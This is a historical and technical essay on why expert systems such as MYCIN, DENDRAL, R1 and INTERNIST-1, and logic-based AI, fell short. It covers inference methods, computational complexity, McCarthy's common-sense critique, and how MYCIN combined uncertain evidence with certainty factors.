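# Why expert systems and logic-based AI fell short, and what that means for machines that learn ethics

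## What expert systems and logic-based AI were

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field, such as choosing an antibiotic, by applying rules that its builders took from human experts. Logic-based AI is a broader research programme. Its researchers write what a machine knows, including common sense, as sentences of mathematical logic, and design the machine to act on what follows from them. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, much of the work in artificial intelligence went into these two approaches, and expert systems also became a commercial product. Neither approach spread as far as its supporters had hoped, and researchers still disagree about why.

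Expert systems and logic-based AI both keep what the machine knows separate from the program that reasons with it. The stored knowledge is called the knowledge base, which *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) describes as a collection of symbolic expressions about a domain that don't fix how anyone will use them. This separation is useful because a person can add a fact, or remove a wrong one, without changing the reasoning program.

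### How an expert system works

The knowledge base of an expert system consists mostly of production rules, which are if-then statements. The system's inference engine applies a rule when its conditions match the facts. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections, had this design, and later builders used it as a model. The if-then form is ancient. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the MYCIN builders' account of the project, mentions Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, on which scribes listed omens in this form. According to one omen, if a man treads on a lizard by accident and kills it, he will defeat his adversary.

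Here are three invented rules, far too crude for a clinic:

- Rule 1: If the patient has bacterial meningitis and tolerates penicillin, then penicillin is a suitable drug.
- Rule 2: If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then the patient has bacterial meningitis.
- Rule 3: If the patient's temperature is above 38 °C, then the patient has a fever.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether penicillin is suitable. The engine starts from that question and works back towards the facts:

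1. It searches the "then" parts of the rules for penicillin and finds Rule 1, which has two conditions. Neither is on record yet.
2. The first condition, meningitis, becomes a subgoal. Rule 2 leads to it, and needs a fever and a stiff neck.
3. Fever becomes a further subgoal. Rule 3 leads to it, and needs a temperature.
4. No rule leads to a temperature, so the program prints a question. The doctor types 39.2. Rule 3 now applies, and the engine records a fever.
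5. No rule leads to a stiff neck either, so the program prints a second question. The doctor types yes. Rule 2 applies, and the engine records meningitis.
6. Back at Rule 1, only the tolerance of penicillin is missing. The doctor answers yes to a third question, and the engine records that penicillin is suitable.

Engineers call this procedure backward chaining. It keeps the consultation short by avoiding unnecessary questions. If the doctor had typed 36.8 at step 4, Rule 3 would have failed, causing Rules 2 and 1 to fail, and the program would not have printed the other two questions. The alternative is forward chaining, in which the user enters the facts first and the engine applies every rule whose conditions they meet, then applies further rules to the results. Given the same facts, both procedures reach the same conclusion about penicillin.

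MYCIN worked backwards in the same way, but with about 500 rules, according to Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. One of them, translated into English, is that if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is a bacteroides. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of a belief, and the three invented rules don't include one. When the rules could not supply a fact, MYCIN printed a question for the doctor. If the doctor could not answer, MYCIN ignored the rule that needed the fact and went on with the others.

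Doctors could also question the program. If a doctor replied to a question by typing WHY, the program showed the rule that the engine was trying to apply, and a second WHY showed the rule that had made the first one relevant. In the penicillin example, typing WHY three times at the temperature question would display Rule 3, then Rule 2, then Rule 1. Van Melle says this was possible because the rules were modular, each a self-contained piece of medical knowledge. He also expected modularity to make the system easy to maintain, because a person could add, delete or change a single rule without drastic effects on the whole.

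### What a set of sentences entails

Logic-based AI uses a richer language. In first-order logic, a writer can name individuals, describe their properties and relations, and generalise with "every" and "some". A short knowledge base about a family shows how this works. The symbol ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".

1. Every parent is older than his or her child: ∀x∀y (Parent(x, y) → Older(x, y))
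2. If one person is older than a second, and the second is older than a third, then the first is older than the third: ∀x∀y∀z (Older(x, y) ∧ Older(y, z) → Older(x, z))
3. Ann is a parent of Bob: Parent(Ann, Bob)
4. Bob is a parent of Cara: Parent(Bob, Cara)

A model of these sentences is any situation or structure in which all four are true. (This sense of "model" is unrelated to a trained neural network.) A family of three, in which Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Cara's father, is a model, and so is a larger family in which Ann has a second child, Dan. Because nothing in the four sentences mentions people, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 are also a model if "Ann", "Bob" and "Cara" name them in that order, "parent of" means "one more than" and "older than" means "greater than".

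A knowledge base entails a sentence when that sentence is true in every model of it. The four sentences entail that Ann is older than Cara. This follows from sentence 2, because Ann is older than Bob and Bob is older than Cara by sentence 1. The four sentences do not entail that Bob is Ann's only child, since that is true in the family of three but false in the family with Dan. Surprisingly, they also do not entail that Cara is *not* older than Ann, because all four are true in a structure where everybody is "older" than everybody, including themselves. To exclude that structure, the author has to add a fifth sentence saying that nobody is older than themselves, which no human reader would need to be told.

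Logicians call a set of sentences categorical when all its models have the same structure. The family sentences are not categorical, even with the fifth one added, because families of three and of four both satisfy them. In everyday speech, however, "categorical" means all-or-nothing. Rule 3 is categorical in that sense, since under it 38.1 °C is a fever and 37.9 °C is not.

A program that draws only entailed conclusions can never get a false result from true premises. But as *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) explains, any description of the natural world leaves something out, so some of the premises will be wrong or incomplete. A program that reasons from them long enough and broadly enough will reach false conclusions, even if every inference is valid.

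### Two traditions and where they met

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who did most to start logic-based AI, proposed in the late 1950s a program that people could improve simply by telling it things. McCarthy (2000), in *Concepts of Logical AI*, still described much the same approach, in which sentences in logic represent an agent's world, goals and present situation, and the agent decides what to do by inferring that an action is appropriate to its goals. The ambition was general from the start. In a 1969 paper, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes divided the problem of intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solutions of problems follow from the facts represented, and the heuristic part is to find those solutions and decide what to do. Delgrande and colleagues date the start of knowledge representation as a field to that paper.

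According to Davis and colleagues, the logicists inherited from mathematical logic the view that reasoning is a form of calculation, typically deduction, and they looked for compact, exact descriptions of it. The builders of rule-based expert systems instead drew on psychology and saw intelligent reasoning as a kind of human behaviour, which might be a large, untidy collection of mechanisms with no concise description. A rule in such a system records the sort of guess that an expert makes. The rule need not be sound, and the builders judged it by whether the program's advice agreed with good human advice.

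The difference affects how much guidance each approach gives its users. Logic determines which conclusions are permissible but, by design, not which are worth drawing. The family sentences entail infinitely many others, nearly all of them useless. An expert writes a production rule because its inference is useful in a certain kind of case. The rule therefore includes a recommendation to draw that inference, but the recommendation suits only one task.

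The two traditions still overlapped. McCarthy observed in *Common Sense Reasoning* that the logic underlying many AI programs usually corresponded to a subset of first-order logic, even though the programs did not directly use the inference rules of any well-known logical system and often mixed up the question of which inferences are correct with the strategy for finding them. Delgrande and colleagues identify Horn logic as a close relative of production rules. A rule in Horn logic has plain conditions joined by "and" and at most one plain conclusion. The three penicillin rules fit that form, but a rule with the conclusion "the patient has either meningitis or encephalitis" does not. Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s, runs on Horn sentences and works backwards from a query much as the engine did above. The match between production rules and Horn logic is looser for real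 expert systems than for invented ones, because MYCIN's rules carried certainty factors and other systems had rules whose "then" part was an action rather than a statement that could be true or false.

### How the cost of reasoning grows

Restricting the form of the rules made reasoning fast, and to see why that mattered one needs a few terms from the theory of computation. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps grows with its size, *n*. Growth is polynomial if a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, bounds the number of steps. It is exponential if the steps multiply by a constant factor each time *n* goes up by one, as 2ⁿ does. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the two compare as follows:

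| Size *n* | Time for *n*³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millionth of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 30 | 27 millionths of a second | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 thousandths of a second | about 37 years |
| 70 | 0.3 thousandths of a second | about 37,000 years |

A faster computer hardly helps with the right-hand column, because a machine a thousand times as fast can solve problems only about ten units larger in the same time. Researchers therefore call a problem tractable when some method solves it in polynomial time even in the worst case.

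Exponential growth turns up quickly in logic. A simple knowledge base might consist of *n* plain statements, each either true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". There are 2ⁿ ways to assign true and false to those statements. To test whether the knowledge base entails a further sentence, one can add the denial of that sentence and look for an assignment that makes everything true. If there is none, the sentence follows. The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ assignments, and nobody has found a method that takes polynomial time in every case. The search is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the large class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A polynomial method for one NP-hard problem would yield a polynomial method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody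 has proved that it doesn't. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and particular instances may be easy.

Horn rules over the same kind of plain statements avoid this difficulty. An engine can apply the rules until they produce nothing new, and because it records each statement at most once, this takes polynomial time.

Inference in full first-order logic is worse than NP-hard because it is undecidable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always stop with a correct answer to whether one first-order sentence follows from others. A systematic search for a proof will eventually find one if the sentence follows, but it may run forever if the sentence does not, and no general test can determine whether a running search will ever end. Designers can restrict the language, as the Horn form does, or accept an engine that misses some correct conclusions or draws some incorrect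 ones. Delgrande and colleagues judge that the early logic-based programs could serve as proofs of concept or theoretical specifications, but could not work under time constraints.

### From DENDRAL to the decline

Expert systems began with DENDRAL, a Stanford chemistry project. In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific problem he could use to study how people form hypotheses. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into when bombarded with electrons. The program listed the structures that the rules of chemical valence allow and used chemists' knowledge to discard the unlikely ones. A first version of the part that listed structures ran that same year. According to *DENDRAL*, a retrospective by the project's leaders (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993),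 the Stanford chemist Carl Djerassi saw at a demonstration how little the program knew, and then assigned specialists from his laboratory to help. One of them worked almost daily with Bruce Buchanan to transfer their expertise to the program. This kind of work was later called "knowledge engineering".

DENDRAL led Feigenbaum and his colleagues to what they called the knowledge principle, that a system performs well mainly because of its specific knowledge, and that a simple method of inference is then enough. This went against the prevailing view in the mid-1960s, which attributed intelligence to general reasoning power. Lindsay and colleagues claim abundant support for the principle, but they concede that one project's success, at a time when the search for general systems was failing, does not settle which approach is better. They also leave open whether DENDRAL was the first expert system.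 Allen Newell, who had brought production rules into AI, called MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems.

Work towards MYCIN started in 1972. The doctors and computer scientists involved first planned a program to flag inappropriate prescriptions, but soon realised that it would need to be expert in choosing antibiotics. They tried to represent the medicine as a network of linked concepts, but found infectious disease too ill-structured for that. They then turned to rules, which the doctors found easier to follow and criticise. In their grant application of October 1973, they promised a program that would give advice, explain it, and eventually learn new rules directly from experts.

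R1, later better known as XCON, made the commercial case for expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used it to check customers' orders for its VAX-11/780 machine, add missing parts and draw up a layout for the technicians. Development began in December 1978. John McDermott (1980), who developed the system, reports in *R1* that by June 1980 it had 772 rules and had configured more than 500 orders since January. In a trial in late 1979, six experts checked its output on 50 orders and found 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. After corrections it configured all 50 properly, but the corrections came from those same orders, so the result is limited evidence of how well it would handle new ones.

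R1 chained forwards, from an order to a finished configuration, and its design shows how knowledge can take the place of search. On average, three different rules could fire after any given rule. A program that explored every branch would therefore face more than a billion sequences after 19 steps, and a configuration took about 800 steps. R1 almost never had to explore, because the conditions of its rules held enough information to pick an acceptable next move. The one exception was the order in which certain modules went onto a connecting cable system, where the program sometimes had to try several arrangements. The method worked because the needed knowledge happened to be available at nearly every step of this task, and McDermott does not present it as a general solution.

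In the 1980s firms sold expert-system "shells", which were inference engines for which customers could supply their own rules. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation computer project, which was built around logic programming. Logic-based research also grew. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue in 1980 on reasoning in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions, and researchers founded a dedicated conference in 1989. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1990) was still urging philosophers to help state common-sense facts in logic.

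By the early 1990s the boom was over, and the computer industry was dropping the term "expert system". Standalone expert systems had declined, along with the hopes attached to them, but rule engines survived inside ordinary business software, so part of what looks like failure was absorption into other products.

There are five main explanations of why the work fell short. One is that the programs lacked common sense and so were brittle, failing suddenly and without warning just outside the cases their builders had foreseen. Another is that the rules imposed sharp cutoffs on matters of degree. A third, more philosophical, is that axioms don't determine what they are about, just as the family sentences could describe either people or numbers. Complexity theorists point to how much computation correct reasoning requires in any language expressive enough to be useful. Engineers who maintained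 large rule bases blamed the labour of acquiring, correcting and extending the knowledge.

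## The case that expert systems lacked common sense

The argument that expert systems fell short because they lacked common sense comes mainly from John McCarthy, who made it while the commercial boom was still under way. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) claimed that hardly any of these programs had certain knowledge and abilities that every ordinary person has. This made them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind and usually didn't recognise their own limitations. He still thought their performance in their own fields was often very impressive, and his main example was MYCIN, one of the best known.

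If a user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes such rapid fluid loss that the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. McCarthy assumed that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too, and would look elsewhere for how to do it.

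McCarthy traced the problem to MYCIN's ontology, the set of things its variables can stand for. The ontology includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death, so the program cannot hold information about those. Even patients are not really part of it. MYCIN asks for many facts about the current patient, but none of its variables stands for a patient, so it never compares one patient's infection with another's. For that reason, McCarthy thought it would be difficult to modify MYCIN to learn from experience.

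### What McCarthy found missing

In *Common Sense Knowledge*, the middle part of the lecture, McCarthy went through six areas of everyday knowledge and asked how each one bears on MYCIN:

- **Change over time.** MYCIN's rules lead from facts about the patient to a treatment, with no forecast of what the treatment will do. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects, so the advice was usually sensible. But nobody could ask the program what would happen if they gave this patient penicillin, or when the patient could go home.
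- **Events that happen at the same time.** In cholera, the antibiotic kills the bacteria while the damaged intestine loses fluid. The AI systems McCarthy knew of described an event by the new situation that results from it, which doesn't cover two processes that overlap. He called this a major unsolved problem for AI as a whole.
- **Objects in space.** Someone who sees a person from the front has a rough idea of the shape of that person's back. McCarthy thought this kind of partial knowledge was hard to express, but probably unimportant for MYCIN.
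- **Knowledge about knowledge.** A more advanced MYCIN might need to infer that Dr Smith knows about cholera because he is a specialist in tropical medicine.
- **Other people's beliefs and wishes.** A patient may refuse a bad-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him that he needs it.
- **Everyday physics.** People know that water from a spilled glass won't splash ten feet, and they know it without solving the equations of fluid flow. MYCIN would need such knowledge only if someone turned it into a robot doctor.

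By McCarthy's own account, only the gaps about time and simultaneous events affected MYCIN as it stood. The other gaps would matter for more ambitious programs.

He also listed gaps in reasoning, though he admitted that the line between knowledge and reasoning isn't firm, since one programmer may state as a fact what another builds into the program's method. MYCIN could apply a general rule to a particular patient, but it never inferred a new general statement. It also didn't have to observe anything, because the doctor typed in the findings. *Common Sense Reasoning* adds that people withdraw conclusions when they learn more. If you know that a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a lift. You drop the idea when you hear that the car is being repaired, then decide to ask after all when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. Ordinary deduction cannot do this, because adding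 a premise never removes a conclusion.

McCarthy doubted that production rules could represent common-sense facts. His example was the fact that two objects often make a noise when they collide. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain why there was or wasn't one, or to infer that a dog will hear an intruder step on the gravel. A production rule states a fact only as part of one procedure, so a programmer would have to anticipate each use and write a separate rule for it.

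### Missing rules and unnoticed limits

A program may fail because none of its rules covers the case, or because it cannot detect that the case is outside its field. McCarthy's examples show that one failure can occur without the other. MYCIN was finished before scientists understood Legionnaires' disease and the bacterium that causes it. When a doctor typed the name of a new bacterium, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", so the doctor could see that the knowledge was missing. With cholera, the program accepted the name and found a drug, but gave no warning that the case was outside its field.

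A programmer could fix either case by adding rules. For cholera, though, somebody would first have to notice the problem, and the fix would do nothing about the next unnoticed one. A general fix would require the program to contain information about where its rules stop being reliable. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted in *Expert Systems* that programs like MYCIN focus sharply on a single task but often don't specify the limits of their knowledge. MYCIN's instructions for users did little to make those limits clear. According to the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the instructions in June 1978 began with an offer of advice on "an appropriate choice of infectious disease therapy", which fits cholera as well as meningitis.

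The rules in expert systems also left out the reasons behind them. Within a few months of joining the MYCIN project in January 1975, William Clancey wrote an essay on why one simple rule about tetracycline was so hard to understand, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993). Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can still prescribe the drug if the child might otherwise die, but a program that stores only the rule has no basis for making that exception. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) argues more generally that experts can break a rule in difficult, non-standard cases because they can reason about its justification.

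McCarthy later explained this more broadly in *Expert Systems and Mathematical Logic* (1989). He observed that whoever builds a formal theory first decides which phenomena to include, and that the theory cannot cover a new one until somebody changes it from outside. Common sense is not limited to phenomena chosen in advance. A formal model of cycling on the Stanford campus would not include sheep, but a cyclist who met a herd there might take another road, walk the bicycle through the herd or ask the shepherd when the way would be clear, even if nothing like it had ever happened there.

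### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN did very well within its field. An earlier evaluation on blood infections was encouraging but hard to interpret, because it was not blind and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore designed a blind trial on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). The task was to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism.

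A doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The researchers ran the program, unmodified, on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a hospital resident and a medical student. Adding the treatment the patient had actually received made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a judge found it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

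| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
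| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Disagreement among the judges helps explain why MYCIN's score of 65% was not higher. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed only penicillin. The other four judges wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The ten prescribers' ratings differed by more than chance would explain, but MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. With ten cases, the safest reading is that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists.

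MYCIN also coped with incomplete information. In one case, purple spots on the skin were an important clue to the type of meningitis. Yu and colleagues report that the program would have treated for that type even without the spots, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid.

These results are consistent with the cholera example. All ten patients had meningitis, so a person had already checked that the problem suited the program. The judges also rated only the choice of drugs. One of the trial's two standards was whether the drugs would work against the organism, and two weeks of tetracycline would presumably have met that standard for a patient dying of cholera. The trial is good evidence about MYCIN's advice on meningitis, but it couldn't have detected the kind of failure McCarthy described.

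### INTERNIST-1 and the excluded cases

INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered a much wider field, the whole of internal medicine. Its knowledge base took 15 person-years to build and described more than 500 diseases, each with a list of the findings that can occur in it. Each finding had one number for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. The program gave a disease points for the findings it would explain. It subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings that the disease left unexplained. The program settled on a disease when it led every competing explanation of the same findings by at least 90 points.

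Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) reported the first systematic test of the program in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. The test used difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. Of the 43 major diagnoses, the program found 25, the hospital's doctors 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients didn't have, while each group of doctors named 13. Miller and colleagues thought the program's performance was remarkably good for such simple methods, but not reliable enough for clinical use.

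They had reviewed 42 cases and kept only the 19 in which every major diagnosis was in the knowledge base. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case has three, the chance that all three are included is about 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, close to the 45% of cases that qualified. They argued that the other cases would not have been a fair test, because the program cannot name a disease it has no entry for. That is reasonable for testing the scoring method, but a hospital can't turn patients away because their diseases are missing from a program. INTERNIST-1 would have missed at least one major diagnosis in each of the 23 excluded cases. Nobody ran those cases, so we don't know whether it would have ended undecided or settled on a wrong disease.

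Some of the errors in the 19 cases fit McCarthy's list. The program could not represent time, so users entered all findings in a single list, whatever order they had appeared in. It also couldn't reason about anatomy. In one case something was pressing on the patient's stomach, and the program could not tell whether it was the pancreas or the liver. It diagnosed a liver tumour, but the patient had an inflamed pancreas. In another case the patient had low potassium, which can help bring on a brain disorder in people with liver disease. The program treated the low potassium as a result of the brain disorder, because its disease descriptions mixed causes with effects.

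So missing common-sense knowledge could cause errors well inside a program's field, but the builders had left some of it out on purpose. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Jack Myers, the physician whose expertise INTERNIST I drew on, recalls that Harry Pople's first version included details of anatomy and how diseases work, and was unsuccessful. Myers thought doctors need such details in only a minority of diagnostic problems.

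### What McCarthy's audience objected to

One member of McCarthy's audience pointed out that MYCIN's advice involves the program, the physician and the patient, and proposed that the patient is safe only if at least two of them have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician is supposed to supply it. He said it was "not clear in the MYCIN case" whether the program needs it too, although many other kinds of program would be useless without it.

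This substantial concession makes the common-sense explanation strongest for programs that act without supervision, and weaker for advisers like MYCIN. The experts McCarthy consulted also disagreed about why MYCIN was not in regular use. Some would have been happy for it to be sold to doctors if someone could keep it up to date with new drugs and diseases. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it had no information about its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots. R1, the program that configured computer orders, also worked without common sense, presumably because the manufacturer controlled what an order could contain.

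A second questioner asked whether a program would need some 20 years of experience to acquire common sense, as a person does. McCarthy answered that the obstacle was not knowing how to make a program learn as people do. If anyone had known in 1963, the program might have been pretty smart by 1983. He described the existing methods of changing programs as "education by brain surgery". The learning programs of the late 1950s could only adjust numbers. Arthur Samuel's checkers program found the best values for its parameters, but some good play depended on recognising a certain kind of position, and no setting of the parameters made it do that. McCarthy concluded that a program can learn a new behaviour only if it can represent the change, and that small changes in behaviour need simple representations.

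The sharpest objection was that McCarthy's thesis was a truism. A questioner complained that saying programs need common sense is like saying he wouldn't have to pay an airline if he could fly. McCarthy disagreed, since MYCIN and chess programs were useful without common sense. But he offered no method for giving programs common sense, and said he had chosen to talk about the problems rather than the progress.

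### Breadth as the cure

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987) compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a steep drop at the edge. People also reach the edge of what they know, but their plateau is broader and the slope gentler, because they can fall back on layers of more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use her general knowledge of electronics. If that fails, she can think of electricity as water and look for leaks, switch the device off and on, or shake it. A program without such layers can make ridiculous mistakes. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

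As another example, suppose someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine in a factory. Most people would realise that the machine can still handle large parts, but that small ones might fall through the hole. A typical expert system for factory scheduling describes the machine at one level of detail, chosen for scheduling, and has no information about base plates from which to work this out.

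Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that, to act intelligently in unexpected situations, a problem solver must often fall back on increasingly general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. They called this the Breadth Hypothesis and meant it to supplement the knowledge principle from the DENDRAL project. They didn't think engineers could get breadth by joining hundreds of existing expert systems, because each relied on its own simplifications and connecting them would itself require common sense.

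They therefore wanted to write the general knowledge down by hand, and Lenat's Cyc project had already begun. They estimated that under a million frames, or structured records of a concept, would be enough for a significant improvement, and that this would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They based the frame count partly on an encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, with about 30 frames for each. They also used Marvin Minsky's guess that people store four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, which comes to 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours to age 21.

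They were more confident than their evidence justified, as they partly acknowledged. They called breadth a hypothesis because they had less hard evidence for it than for the knowledge principle. Most of their evidence was a record of programs getting stuck. Language programs, for instance, needed facts about the world to tell that "pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "the ink is in the pen". Such cases support the diagnosis, but they don't show that a program with a million more facts would fail gradually.

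McCarthy agreed that programs needed this knowledge, but doubted that adding more entries would be enough. In a letter about a draft of the paper, he asked whether someone could tell MYCIN about events in time by adding rules, or would have to rewrite it with a new ontology (McCarthy, 1987). He guessed that it needed a new foundation, to which programmers could move the old rules more or less intact. He also asked how a program would combine facts from separate subjects. A program might have information about horses and about children's birthday parties, but nothing that connects them, when someone suggests bringing a horse to a party to give rides. To plan this, it would have to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, what to do with the frightened ones, and whether the others should watch while each child rides. McCarthy thought this required logic or something equivalent.

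McCarthy had made a similar point in the panel discussion that accompanied his lecture. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus suggested that the work would take 300 years, McCarthy said that human-level AI might take anywhere from 5 to 500 years, and that the delay would come from the need for conceptual advances, not from the time it takes to enter data. Lenat and Feigenbaum's published paper lists time, space and belief among the things that researchers didn't yet know how to represent well. They planned to work through encyclopedia and newspaper articles and extend the representation whenever something was awkward to express.

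## The case that rules draw sharper lines than the world has

A program can hold every relevant fact and still give bad advice if it has to treat each one as either true or false. In the penicillin example, a temperature of 37.9 °C fails the fever rule, so the program stops looking for meningitis, however stiff the patient's neck is. Some researchers blamed this all-or-nothing treatment of facts for the troubles of expert systems and logic-based AI. They objected that evidence is often weak, most generalisations have exceptions, and many categories have no clear boundary. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

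### From flowcharts to decision analysis

The computer scientist Peter Szolovits and the physician Stephen Pauker addressed the problem of weak evidence in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medical Diagnosis* (1978). They placed medical reasoning on a range from categorical to probabilistic. The categorical end is the flowchart, where each answer sends the doctor down one branch and closes the others. A flowchart is quick and needs no numbers, but one borderline answer near the top can lead to the wrong treatment. The probabilistic end is decision analysis, where the doctor estimates how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, then picks the action with the best average outcome.

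Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of bacterial meningitis, and that leaving the disease untreated does 100 units of harm while treating someone who doesn't have it does 2. On average, withholding treatment does 0.10 × 100 = 10 units of harm and giving it does 0.90 × 2 = 1.8, so the doctor should treat. With these figures, treatment is the better choice at any probability above about 2%. A flowchart with the branch "if the patient has meningitis, treat" doesn't cover a 10% chance. Its author could add a branch for suspected meningitis, but would need a calculation like this one to decide how much suspicion is enough.

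Szolovits and Pauker thought an expert program would need categorical reasoning to narrow the case to a few possibilities, and probabilistic reasoning to compare them and help choose a treatment. They examined MYCIN, INTERNIST and two other programs, PIP for kidney disease and CASNET for glaucoma. In 1993 they returned to the comparison in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*. The table draws on both papers.

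| Program | How it weighed evidence | What it did about several diseases at once |
|---|---|---|
| CASNET | Formulas that mixed probability, fuzzy sets and rules of thumb, on a network of causes | Covered only one disease |
| MYCIN | Certainty factors | Proposed treatment for every infection it strongly suspected |
| PIP | A score for how well each disease fitted the findings | Treated diseases as rivals unless a stored link connected them |
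| INTERNIST | Coarse scores, roughly like logarithms of odds | Divided the findings among diseases, which worked poorly for related diseases |

All four programs used numbers to weigh evidence, so the simple complaint about all-or-nothing rules does not apply to them. Some of their faults were also unrelated to sharp cutoffs. Szolovits and Pauker describe a patient with two diseases, one of which raises the level of an ion in the blood while the other lowers it. The two effects may cancel, leaving a normal reading. A program that only stores links between diseases and findings would be unlikely to link either disease to a normal level, and finer numbers on the links wouldn't help. The program needs an account of how the diseases act on the body. Such cases are common, because doctors often prescribe drugs to offset the effects of a disease.

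The builders had a practical reason for not using ordinary probability theory. In 1978 Szolovits and Pauker argued that using it in full would require far too many estimates. Ten findings that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, so a doctor would have to supply 1,023 probabilities for every disease (the last follows from the rest). If the findings were independent in patients with the disease, ten probabilities per disease would be enough, but Szolovits and Pauker thought that assumption was clearly false in general.

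### How MYCIN combined evidence

MYCIN's certainty factors were a way around this shortage of data. The program combined the factors of all the rules that supported the same conclusion. If one rule supports a conclusion with strength *x* and another with strength *y*, both positive, the combined strength is

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

Suppose one rule gives a certainty of 0.6 that a particular organism is present, which leaves 0.4 to reach full certainty. A second rule with strength 0.5 adds half of what is left, or 0.2, so the total is 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never goes above 1.

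In MYCIN's original scoring method, a single rule against a conclusion could cancel any amount of support for it. The program added up the support and the opposition separately and subtracted the second from the first. If many rules had raised the support to 0.999 and one rule opposed the conclusion with strength 0.8, the result was 0.199, just below the 0.2 that MYCIN required before it would use a conclusion in further rules. The builders later divided the difference by one minus the smaller number, which in this example gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.995. Szolovits and Pauker call the scheme "idiosyncratic" and mention that its poor results in practice had forced a revision.

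Likelihood ratios make it easier to see what the 0.8 means. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Szolovits, in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* (1995), borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a drunken neighbour reports that a burglar alarm is ringing. If he is twice as likely to say so when it is ringing as when it isn't, the ratio is 2. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by the ratio, or by both ratios if there are two independent pieces of evidence.

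David Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) that the revised scheme can be read this way. A positive certainty factor *x* corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *x*). The strength of 0.6 becomes a ratio of 2.5, and 0.5 becomes 2. Their product, 5, converts back to 0.8, the same value that MYCIN's formula gives.

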